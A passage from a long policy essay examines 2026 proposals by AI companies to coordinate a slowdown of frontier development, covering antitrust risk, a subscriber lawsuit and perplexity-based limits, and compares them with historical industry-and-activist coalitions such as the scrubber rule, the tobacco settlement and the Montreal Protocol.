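| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court might condemn it without considering safety |
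| Congress requires a pause when models reach a set level of ability | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary pause is safest legally but does the least to stop a competitor from carrying on. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. He is clearly right about safety work that OpenAI does alone, but less clearly so about limits it negotiates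 with its rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly expressed interest in cooperating before the events of 2026. A November 2025 paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes an earlier appeal by Anthropic for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are legal. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. We can't tell from these statements how the companies would use an exemption.

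Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He had a point, because a law requiring companies to slow down would make most of the exemption unnecessary. But President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, so companies that wanted to slow down could reasonably ask for both in the hope of getting at least one.

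The Trump administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay. A waiver for "safety conversations" would let companies compare test results but not agree on release dates. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but still want to find a way to hold safety talks.

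Even if federal agencies granted a waiver, state attorneys general could still sue the companies, and so could customers, who can collect three times their losses. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

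The subscribers do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, or to one company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their case depends on the claim that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an agreement. In those statements, rivals endorsed the same aim on the same day. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, since competitors often act alike without one. Amodei's essay helps the defence because it describes coordination as a future step that needs government support. The July statement helps the plaintiffs even less, because its signatories were petitioning the government.

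The subscribers would also have to show harm, and they sued six days after the essay appeared. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also made a safety argument, saying that AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". When Huamani reported on the case the next day, only the complaint had been filed. The court had not ruled on whether there was an agreement or whether the four subscribers could represent others.

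In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts to a question about antitrust and AI safety in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber's members include large companies, but companies seeking an exemption would not have wanted this answer. Felstead had also asked for guidance, and the Justice Department and FTC had already opened an inquiry into new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. Companies could use guidance to see which discussions are safe, but it would not bind the courts.

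Meanwhile the White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

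### Choosing a limit

A joint slowdown needs some way to measure progress. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

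Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or word fragments, it is

*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)*

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th one before seeing it. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. At one in five, it would be 5. Lower is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

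Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at writing software or planning a cyberattack without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

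The choice of measure could favour one company, just as a required safety test can. A limit on perplexity would restrict a company that improves its models by training them on more text, but might hardly affect one that relies on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection might also serve Anthropic's interests, but other researchers can check it by comparing perplexity with performance on real tasks.

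### The cartel reading and the collective-action reading

Critics see the beginnings of a cartel. They argue that the leading companies would keep their lead, spend less on the race and face less pressure to cut prices, while customers waited longer for better models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down.

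Supporters of pacing see a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company has a reason not to. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to less careful rivals without making the world much safer, so each would slow down only if the others did.

A company's unwillingness to slow down alone does not show whether it is motivated by safety or profit, because members of a cartel are also unwilling to cut back alone. Suppose two companies each earn $6 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so neither will slow down without an agreement. If both would earn $8 billion by slowing down together, they have a commercial reason to agree, and customers should worry. If both would earn only $5 billion, they would need some other reason, such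 as fear of a disaster.

These figures are invented. Outsiders cannot observe the real ones, and the companies may not know them either. A slowdown could also raise profits while preventing a disaster, in which case both readings would be correct. But the terms of an agreement offer some clues about which purpose it serves.

| What to check | More like a cartel | More like a safety agreement |
|---|---|---|
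| Who bears the cost | Everyone slows by the same proportion | The most capable models wait while others catch up |
| New companies | Existing members decide who may join | Any company that meets a published standard may proceed |
| What companies discuss | Prices, customers or who releases which product | Test results, accidents and safeguards |
| Who verifies | Only the members see the results | An independent body reports to the public or a regulator |
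| When the limit ends | Never, or when the members choose | On a fixed date, or when a developer proves its safeguards |

### Applying the test to the 2026 proposals

How much a slowdown hurts the leading company depends on whether the rule limits how fast companies advance or how capable their systems can become. If a rule halves everyone's speed, a company three months behind needs six months to reach the leader's present position, which doubles the lead. If the leader instead has to wait at a fixed level of ability, that company catches up in three months. OpenAI's proposed limits would work the second way, at least until the leader showed that it had adequate safeguards.

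Anthropic's position is harder to determine. In an August post reproduced by The Code, Amodei wrote that pacing would hold back the best models but not those catching up. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". These claims are hard to reconcile, because a leader that waits while others catch up loses some of its advantage.

Amodei's later plan for legislation included "speed limits" to stop AI from fully automating the development of its successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Whether these would protect Anthropic's lead depends on whether companies behind the frontier would have to obey them too. Amodei also wrote that obeying safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits (noted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Leading companies would then still have to pay for accidents caused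 by their own carelessness, which counts somewhat against the cartel reading.

New companies are a problem for any safety agreement, and the proposals do not yet settle how to treat them. If an agreement exempts them, one of them could build the dangerous model that the others had agreed to delay, but if it covers them, they have to obey rules that their competitors wrote. To offer equal terms, an agreement would have to apply the same published test to every model with the same abilities and give existing members no vote on the result.

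Chinese developers would probably stay out of the agreement at first, which would weaken a cartel because customers could switch to Chinese models that are only a few months behind. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips. A cartel would want them too, to hold back outside competitors, but many sincere safety advocates also want them, so his support is poor evidence of either motive.

Neither Amodei's plan nor the OpenAI proposal calls for companies to discuss prices or divide up customers, and the lawsuit, as Huamani describes it, concerns only the speed of development. Release dates are harder to classify. A company might need to tell others that it has delayed a dangerous model, but a rival that learns of the delay also learns that it can safely put off a price cut. Publishing these notices, or sending them to a regulator first, would reduce that risk.

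Amodei's plan does relatively well on verification because outsiders would work inside each company. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Inspection alone proves little in any case, since cartels also need to catch members who cheat. It matters more whether evaluators can publish findings that embarrass the company, and whether anyone has the power to act on them.

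The OpenAI limits would also change over time, which a cartel might not want. But the companies or a regulator would still have to decide when safeguards were adequate. If the leading companies decided, they could delay a rival by finding fault with its safeguards, or approve one another's too easily. Anthropic's institute said in June that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. By early December the companies had proposed measures and principles but had not agreed on who would decide.

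## What similar coalitions produced in other industries

AI companies have not agreed on a joint slowdown, so nobody can judge its results yet. Mixed coalitions in other industries won their rules decades ago. Some of those rules did a great deal of good, while others mostly enriched their supporters. For each rule, it is useful to ask who gained, what the public got, and whether another rule would have achieved as much at lower cost.

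### High-sulfur coal and cleaner air

Yandle nominated the scrubber requirement for the "bootlegger-Baptist award for the 1970s". Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School wrote a long critical history of the requirement in 1980. *The Clean Air Act*, published in *Regulation*, summarised their history the next year.

In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power stations to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, per million British thermal units of energy. A utility could comply by installing a scrubber or burning low-sulfur coal. Utilities from Illinois to Louisiana started buying low-sulfur coal from the West, which alarmed eastern coal producers.

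When Congress revised the law in 1976 and 1977, it could have lowered the limit and let utilities choose how to meet it. Eastern coal interests wanted Congress to keep the limit and require scrubbers everywhere, because a utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had little reason to pay for cleaner coal. The United Mine Workers lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition. Environmental groups liked scrubbers because they were easy to understand and could be installed at every power station. These groups also wanted to protect the clean air of the West, where utilities already burned low-sulfur coal. The coalition settled for ambiguous wording in the statute and put clearer demands in the committee reports, without ever asking Congress for an explicit scrubber requirement.

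The sulfur content of coal varies so much that requiring scrubbers does not determine how much pollution a plant emits. According to Ackerman and Hassler, a scrubber that removes 70% of the sulfur still lets through 0.3 pounds with the cleanest coal and 3 pounds with the dirtiest. They thought the EPA's standard would waste tens of billions of dollars and leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than the alternatives would.

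Smith and Randle disputed this in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981). They said Ackerman and Hassler had mostly criticised a 1978 proposal, which would have required every new power station to remove 90% of its sulfur dioxide. The final 1979 rule let stations burning low-sulfur coal remove less. Its capital costs from 1983 to 2000 would be $48 billion, compared with $82 billion under the proposal and $40 billion under the 1971 rule. National emissions in 1995 would be 14% lower than under the 1971 rule, but only 3% lower in the Midwest. The EPA's modelling also suggested that a lower limit would have cost almost the same as the final rule and cut emissions by about as much.

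If Smith and Randle were right, the coalition cost the public far less than its critics thought. But both men had worked at the EPA, and Smith had managed one of the studies they cited. They also assumed in their figures that utilities would use "dry" scrubbers, a cheaper type that utilities had only begun to build at full scale. With the older type, complying would have cost another $1.2 billion a year.

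The rule also gave utilities a reason to keep running old power stations, which did not need scrubbers. Scrubbers made up about $200 million of the $1 billion price of a large new station, according to Regulation. Regulation's *An Acid Test for Congress* cites a 1979 study of the EPA's options that found a stricter scrubbing requirement would raise both costs and emissions, even if every scrubber worked perfectly.

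In 1990, Congress capped total sulfur dioxide emissions and let power stations trade permits to emit. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) reports that this cut emissions for less than conventional regulation would have cost. The savings were smaller than economists expected, partly because some utilities bought scrubbers when switching to lower-sulfur coal would have been cheaper. The earlier rule, which benefited the eastern mines, therefore gave the public somewhat cleaner air but probably at a higher price than necessary, though the size of the waste is still disputed.

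### Owls, meatpackers and steam carriages

In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules stopped logging on millions of acres of public forest in the Pacific Northwest to protect the northern spotted owl. Lumber prices rose sharply. Yandle cites a 1992 Wall Street Journal report on Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that owned large forests. The company had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its land, while the government had closed more than five million acres of federal timberland. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter, 81% more than a year earlier.

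The newspaper called these profits "owl-driven", but house building was also recovering from a recession, which would have raised lumber prices anyway. There is only slight evidence that Weyerhaeuser pushed for the federal restrictions, though it did employ biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. The public gained protected old forest, but the owl has continued to decline, largely because a competing species, the barred owl, moved into its range. The owl needs old forest, so it is hard to identify a much cheaper way to protect it. A tax on the windfall would have returned some of the money to the public.

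Meatpackers played a more active part in the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on lessons for AI regulation, describes how the largest packers at first opposed federal inspection. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, customers stopped trusting the product. The large packers then wanted a federal inspector's approval and supported the law, as long as taxpayers paid for the inspections.

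The public got continuous inspection of meat, which shoppers could not easily check themselves. The note also cites the historian Gabriel Kolko, who argued that the law favoured big business by standardising production costs and driving smaller competitors out. But the law covered only meat sold across state lines or abroad, so a small packer that sold only within its own state could avoid federal inspection until Congress extended the system in 1967. This exemption limited the burden on small companies but left their customers less protected. Charging packers for inspection would have put the cost on the companies that gained from it, though it would not have reduced that cost.

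Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 did much more to hold back newcomers. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required each to have a crew of three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Members of Parliament had good reason to worry, because steam engines weighing 12 to 14 tons frightened horses and had already killed people. But railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade also lobbied for strict limits to protect their business. A limit based on a vehicle's weight and brakes could have protected pedestrians without restricting light vehicles as tightly as heavy steam engines. Parliament did not free light vehicles from the old speed limits until 1896, about a decade after the first practical petrol cars appeared.

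### The tobacco settlement

In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. In an interview with Carolina Journal, Yandle said that health groups supported the deal because they wanted less smoking, and that the companies "got a cartel". He said the companies doubled their prices as soon as they signed, so smokers paid for the settlement and the companies' profits rose markedly. Tax increases also helped raise cigarette prices over the next few years.

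A cartel needs more than higher prices, because a new company can usually undercut them. The states helped protect the companies that had settled from such competition by passing laws that made other cigarette makers pay into escrow accounts based on their sales. The public justification was that a company that had not settled might one day lose a lawsuit and be unable to pay.

The public benefited from the tobacco settlement, which limited cigarette advertising and raised prices enough to discourage some people from smoking. The states spent most of the settlement money on things other than programmes to help people quit. Yandle said the money was reserved for those programmes, but the states were free to spend it as they liked. A cigarette tax could have raised prices just as much without protecting anyone from competition, and legislators would have had to vote for it openly.

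### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful rule in this group. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and the American company DuPont, which supported the protocol, made about a quarter of the world's supply.

DuPont argued for years that the evidence was too weak to justify strict limits on CFCs, but in 1986 it came out in support of an international limit. It said it could have substitutes ready within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained freely available. Unlike a purely American law, an international rule would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

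The timing suggests that a bootlegger's calculation was not the whole explanation. In early March 1988, six months after countries signed the protocol, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to phase out CFCs. The evidence of harm had become stronger in those few weeks, while the company's prospects for selling substitutes had hardly changed. DuPont may also have feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

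The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they agreed that rich countries would stop almost all CFC production by 1996. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty bans. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

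The Montreal Protocol already had much of what economists recommend as a cheaper form of regulation. It limited the amount of each chemical and left companies to find replacements. The United States gave existing producers tradable production allowances, and these producers could charge more as CFCs became scarce. From 1990 it also taxed CFCs, which recovered some of that gain for the public.

### Research on companies that support stricter rules

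Some political scientists have found that mixed coalitions can help raise environmental standards. In *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, DeSombre (1995) studied the origins of 13 American laws that used or threatened import restrictions to make other countries adopt conservation measures. She wanted to know whether the laws were simply protectionist.

She found a common sequence. Environmental groups and an American industry might first fight over a new standard. Once the industry had to obey it, companies joined the environmental groups in demanding that foreign competitors bear the same cost or lose access to the American market. In the late 1980s, for example, the government made American shrimpers fit their nets with devices that let sea turtles escape. Congress then banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection.

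The shrimpers gained from the import ban, but they had not invented the standard in order to get the ban. The order of events is therefore useful evidence about a company's motives, because a company that already bears the cost of a rule has an ordinary reason to want its competitors to bear it too. DeSombre examined only laws that Congress had passed, so her study can't show how often such coalitions fail. Finding a coalition behind a law also doesn't show that the law saved any animals.

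*Trading up* (Vogel, 1995) compared environmental and consumer rules in Europe, North America and world trade negotiations. Vogel argued that trade can strengthen countries' rules when a large, rich market has strict ones, because foreign companies have to meet them to sell there. Many people had feared that countries would instead weaken their rules to attract business. Companies from the stricter country can also gain if other countries copy its standards, since they have already adapted. German carmakers, for example, already built cars with catalytic converters for the American market, so they had less to fear than French and Italian competitors when Europe considered similar standards.

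Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state whose environmental rules other places often adopted. The LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) of a later book by Vogel explains that California's large market helped, as did its capable agencies and its investment in research. Vogel compared case histories, a method better suited to showing how standards spread than how often they do.

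Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) provides the most direct test of the commercial motive. It examines why companies support climate regulation that raises their own costs. In its mathematical model, two competing companies offer campaign contributions, a policymaker chooses how strict regulation will be, and the companies then decide how much to produce. Stricter regulation raises both companies' costs, but by less for the one that can adapt more easily. As in other models of raising rivals' costs, that company supports regulation only if its advantage is large enough to leave it better off.

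Kennard then examined lobbying for a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. She used detailed geographic data to estimate how much each company's competitors would have to spend, since regions that depend on coal face higher costs. Companies whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill.

In the aluminium industry, for example, Alcoa supported the bill. It had long-term contracts that supplied nearly 70% of its smelting with hydroelectric power. Its competitor Noranda, whose single smelter in Missouri ran on electricity generated almost entirely from coal, opposed the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

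Kennard also describes the utility Xcel Energy, which opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the requirement was much harder on its competitors, which had older gas-fired power stations. It gained market share and joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to changes like this because they usually treat a company's position as fixed. A company's opposition to a bill is therefore a poor guide to what it will want after the bill passes.

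Alcoa's gain also differs from that of the eastern coal mines, because a climate law that takes business from coal-powered smelters does what its Baptists want. Kennard's results are good evidence that companies consider their competitors' costs, but they do not show that a rule companies support for that reason is harmful.

### How usual are mixed coalitions?

These cases show that mixed coalitions are common, but not that most regulation depends on them. Writers usually choose a rule that passed and then look for its beneficiaries. Boudreaux and Meiners's collection in honour of Yandle, for instance, includes chapters on tyre-pressure sensors, health insurance and tobacco. Each chapter is informative, but because the collection covers only coalitions that somebody noticed, it cannot show how many rules passed without one.

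Proposals with both kinds of supporter can still fail. Environmental groups and companies including Alcoa, BP and Duke Energy supported the 2009 climate bill. The House passed it, but it stalled in the Senate after Republican voters turned against it. Yandle listed ethanol producers, natural gas companies and Enron's renewable energy division as potential beneficiaries of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, but the United States never ratified it.

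A proper estimate would start with a large sample of proposals and record who supported each one before the vote. DeSombre covered a whole group of laws but no failed proposals. Kennard compared supporters with other companies, but only on one bill. The Arkansas alcohol petitions come closest because they include contests with and without the liquor stores' money, but they concern one product in one state. Until someone studies a broader sample, "normal route" is a reasonable guess based on many examples.

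### The risk of finding a bootlegger everywhere

Almost any rule makes somebody richer, even if only the companies that sell the equipment it requires, so anyone who starts with a rule and looks for a winner will nearly always find one. Yandle wrote that, once people understand the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork". He meant this as a point in its favour, but a theory that fits almost every rule can't show which rules were captured by the businesses that profit from them. Richard McKenzie recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners that people who discussed the idea over coffee used to ask what was wrong with it, because it seemed "too neat and settled".

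In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes, so makers would need its approval for new products. *Baptists, Bootleggers, and E-Cigarettes* (Adler, Morriss and colleagues, including Yandle, 2016) describes another mixed coalition. Health groups wanted strict rules, and cigarette companies would benefit if small e-cigarette makers could not afford the application. The researchers warned that the result might harm public health, because e-cigarettes appear to be much less dangerous than cigarettes. They also had an interest in the dispute. In an earlier article, *Bootleggers, Baptists, and E-Cigs*, Adler, Meiners and colleagues disclosed that the e-cigarette maker NJOY had paid them for a study of the market, though they said the company did not control their conclusions.

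*E-Cigarette Regulation*, a reply to their work in the Yale Journal on Regulation, accepts much of the bootleggers-and-Baptists account of earlier tobacco policy. Altria, the largest cigarette company, negotiated with health groups over the 2009 law that requires approval for new tobacco products, and it wanted to make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. But the reply argues that nobody was thinking about e-cigarettes when Congress wrote that requirement. The FDA was then trying to regulate them as drug devices, until a court ruled that it had to use the tobacco law. When the FDA began regulating them under that law, the approval requirement applied automatically.

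According to the reply, tobacco companies' comments to the FDA offered almost no support for its e-cigarette rule, except on child safety. The exception was the parent company of R.J. Reynolds, which asked for a ban on refillable devices when Reynolds sold only non-refillable ones. A good case that a company acted as a bootlegger would start with a request like that, but the wider accusation relied mainly on who stood to gain.

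Andrew Morriss's chapter in Boudreaux and Meiners is titled *Which Bootleggers? Which Baptists?*, and every such accusation should answer both questions. An industry rarely has a single interest. In the coal dispute, eastern mines wanted scrubbers, western mines wanted a lower limit, and utilities wanted to spend as little as possible. Environmental groups had conflicting aims too, because the rule that protected clean air in the West removed the reason to burn cleaner coal in the Midwest. If Congress had chosen the lower limit, someone could have called the western mines the bootleggers. The theory explains either result afterwards, but it would have been more useful if it had predicted which coalition would win.

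The partners can also change sides. In 1979 EPA planners proposed cutting the sulfur limit by more than half, to a level that the dirtiest eastern coal could not have met even with scrubbers. Environmental groups welcomed the lower limit, but the coal producers joined the utilities in opposing it. Anyone who names a coalition therefore needs to say which version of the rule it supported.

Yandle's claim that lasting regulation needs both kinds of supporter would be weaker if many lasting rules had no commercial supporter. Women's suffrage may be an example, although it is a political right and not a regulation. McKenzie notes that the alcohol industry opposed it in New Zealand and the United States because it expected women to vote for limits on drinking. Women won the vote and have kept it. Bans on smoking in bars are closer to ordinary regulation, and most have lasted even though tobacco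 companies and many bar owners fought them. A defender of Yandle's claim could reply that makers of nicotine gum gained from the bans, but if a small gain to a company that did little lobbying counts as support, no rule could be a counterexample.

A fair test would set the standard of evidence in advance. The investigator would count a company as a bootlegger only if the company, or someone it paid, had asked for the rule before the vote, and if it could expect to gain more than it spent on complying. The investigator would also predict which clauses the company would fight to keep. The Indiana liquor stores would count as bootleggers, because they gave up the Sunday sales ban but kept the restriction on who can sell cold beer. Weyerhaeuser probably would not meet the standard on the published evidence.

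### What the better rules had in common

Whether a rule succeeds seems to depend a good deal on where its commercial supporters' profits come from, though half a dozen cases chosen by other people cannot prove this.

| Case | What the rule controlled | How its commercial beneficiaries made money | Result for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers | How power stations cleaned their smoke | Selling high-sulfur coal | Somewhat less pollution, at a disputed and probably excessive cost |
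| Spotted owl | Where companies could log | Selling timber from other land at higher prices | Protected forest, but fewer owls |
| Meat inspection | Conditions in packing plants | Selling meat that customers trusted again | Continuous inspection, paid for by taxpayers |
| Locomotive Act | The speed and crew of road vehicles | Facing less competition from those vehicles | Fewer dangers on the road, but little room for a new technology |
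| Tobacco settlement | Advertising and, in effect, prices | Selling cigarettes at higher prices | Less smoking, but weaker competition |
| Montreal Protocol | The quantity of harmful chemicals | Selling substitutes | A recovering ozone layer |

DuPont could earn more from substitutes as CFCs disappeared, so its interests moved closer to the public's. The meatpackers also needed their product to be cleaner, or at least to look cleaner. The eastern mines and the cigarette companies profited from the harmful product itself, so they had strong reason to resist a rule that would greatly reduce its use. The equivalent question for an AI law is whether its commercial supporters would earn more because models became safer or only because fewer companies could sell them.

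The form of the rule mattered too. The Montreal Protocol and the 1990 sulfur programme limited the harmful substance, and outsiders could measure whether pollution was falling. The scrubber rule and the Locomotive Act specified how companies had to operate, much like the required technologies on Yandle's list of clues. But a rule can limit a harm only if someone can measure it. Inspectors in 1906 could not test every piece of meat for disease, so they had to watch how the packers worked.

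The Montreal Protocol was also easier to correct. Governments met regularly to review the science and tightened the limits twice within five years of signing. The original target, a 50% cut, would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer. DuPont's support helped secure the first agreement, but most of the public benefit came from the later ones.

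## Whether a self-interested supporter counts against a rule

Companies that expected to profit backed both the treaty that is repairing the ozone layer and the scrubber rule that probably cost the public too much. So a supporter's profit doesn't settle whether a rule is good, but it may be a reason to doubt the arguments for the rule, the reliability of its supporters, or the process that produced it. These doubts need separate treatment because an unreliable company can still make a true claim, and legislators can pass a sound law in an unfair way.

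### Judging an argument by its origin

Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the argument that smoking bans are suspect because Nazi Germany had one. We have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, so the history of the bans is irrelevant. The source of an argument for an AI law is also irrelevant when people can check the argument. If an executive warns that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and independent scientists test the model and agree, the executive's shares in the company no longer matter.

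Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but that would not make it right either. Similarly, neither evidence that Anthropic wanted a better reputation nor the fact that it accepted new duties can prove whether SB 53 is a good law.

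A claim's origin does matter when people can't check the claim themselves. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* points out that we trust a chess move from the computer Deep Blue because we understand how its program searches for moves, although we could never do the search ourselves. Most legislators similarly can't test an AI model for dangerous abilities, so they have to ask how someone reached a conclusion and whether that method usually works.

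Klement also distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones, which many critics who allege capture fail to do. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is unreliable, but it is right half the time, so nobody should take its "yes" to mean "no". An anti-reliable source is wrong more often than it is right. If a company supports whatever rules are profitable for it, its support is worthless as evidence, but this does not show that a rule it supports is bad. A critic would also need to show that the rules profitable for the company are usually bad.

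Klement defends one appeal to motives that only looks like the fallacy. Some people argue that AI must be dangerous because even the executives who build it say so. They assume the best explanation for these warnings is that the executives have seen the danger. A critic can fairly offer another explanation, such as Andreessen's, that the executives want a cartel. If that explanation is better, the argument from their warnings fails. AI may still be dangerous, and people can use other evidence to argue that it is, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

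### How much a company's support is worth

Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave out the reliability of the source. They prefer a Bayesian approach, which can include it. Under Bayes' rule, how much new evidence should change a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

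Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a proposed rule is good, meaning that it would do more good than harm. A company that would profit from the rule then announces its support. It might well have done so in any case, so suppose the chance of its support was 90% if the rule is good and 80% if it is bad. The chance that the rule is good is now

*(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53*

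The company's support has raised your estimate from 50% to about 53%. If the supporter were instead a company that would lose money from the rule, its support would be less likely in either case, say 30% if the rule is good and 5% if it is bad. The same calculation would then raise your estimate from 50% to about 86%, because this company is six times as likely to support a good rule as a bad one.

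| What you learn | Chance of this if the rule is good | Chance of this if the rule is bad | New chance that the rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would profit supports it | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| A company that would profit opposes it | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| A company that would lose supports it | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| A company that would lose opposes it | 70% | 95% | 42% |

All the inputs are invented, but other plausible numbers would give a similar pattern. You learn little when a company acts in its own interest and much more when it doesn't. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) makes this point about foreign policy, using Calvert's 1985 model of political advice. If an adviser who usually favours military action argues against it, a leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

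In this example, a profiting company's support never counts against the rule. It would count against the rule only if the company were more likely to support bad rules than good ones. If the company had a 60% chance of supporting a good rule and a 90% chance of supporting a bad one, its support would lower your estimate of the chance that the rule is good from 50% to 40%. This pattern could occur if the same clause made a rule both profitable and harmful, such as a ban on free competing models that made nobody safer. But a critic who finds such a clause can argue against it directly, since it would be bad whoever supported it.

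Often you won't know whether a company would gain or lose from a rule. If you think the two are equally likely and the company supports the rule, the chance that the rule is good rises from 50% to 59%, and the chance that the company expects to profit rises from 50% to 83%. Someone who sees Anthropic endorse a bill can therefore reasonably become more suspicious of Anthropic and slightly more favourable to the bill.

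The 86% figure is based on the assumption that supporting the rule is risky for the company. Supporting a bill that a governor is sure to veto carries very little risk. If a company that would lose from a doomed bill had a 30% chance of supporting it when it was good and a 20% chance when it was bad, its support would raise your estimate only to 60%. Amodei says Anthropic thought SB 1047 would probably be vetoed, so a sceptic could discount its August letter. Amodei's account of trying to win over other companies would be a good answer to the sceptic if one of those companies confirmed it.

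A company can also be both biased and well informed. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), who studied how people judge sources of information, gave the example of a used-car salesman who knows what his cars are worth but stands to profit from overstating their value. A buyer who knows that salesmen usually add about 10% can subtract it. Legislators can adjust a company's figures in the same way, but not a bare statement of support. A company's estimate of what an audit would cost may therefore be more useful than its opinion of the bill, even if exaggerated, because legislators can compare the estimate with what auditors charge.

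### Equal scepticism towards opponents

Opponents of a rule, such as the companies that fought SB 1047, have interests too. In the example, opposition from a company that would lose money lowers your estimate from 50% to 42%, so it is only weak evidence against the rule.

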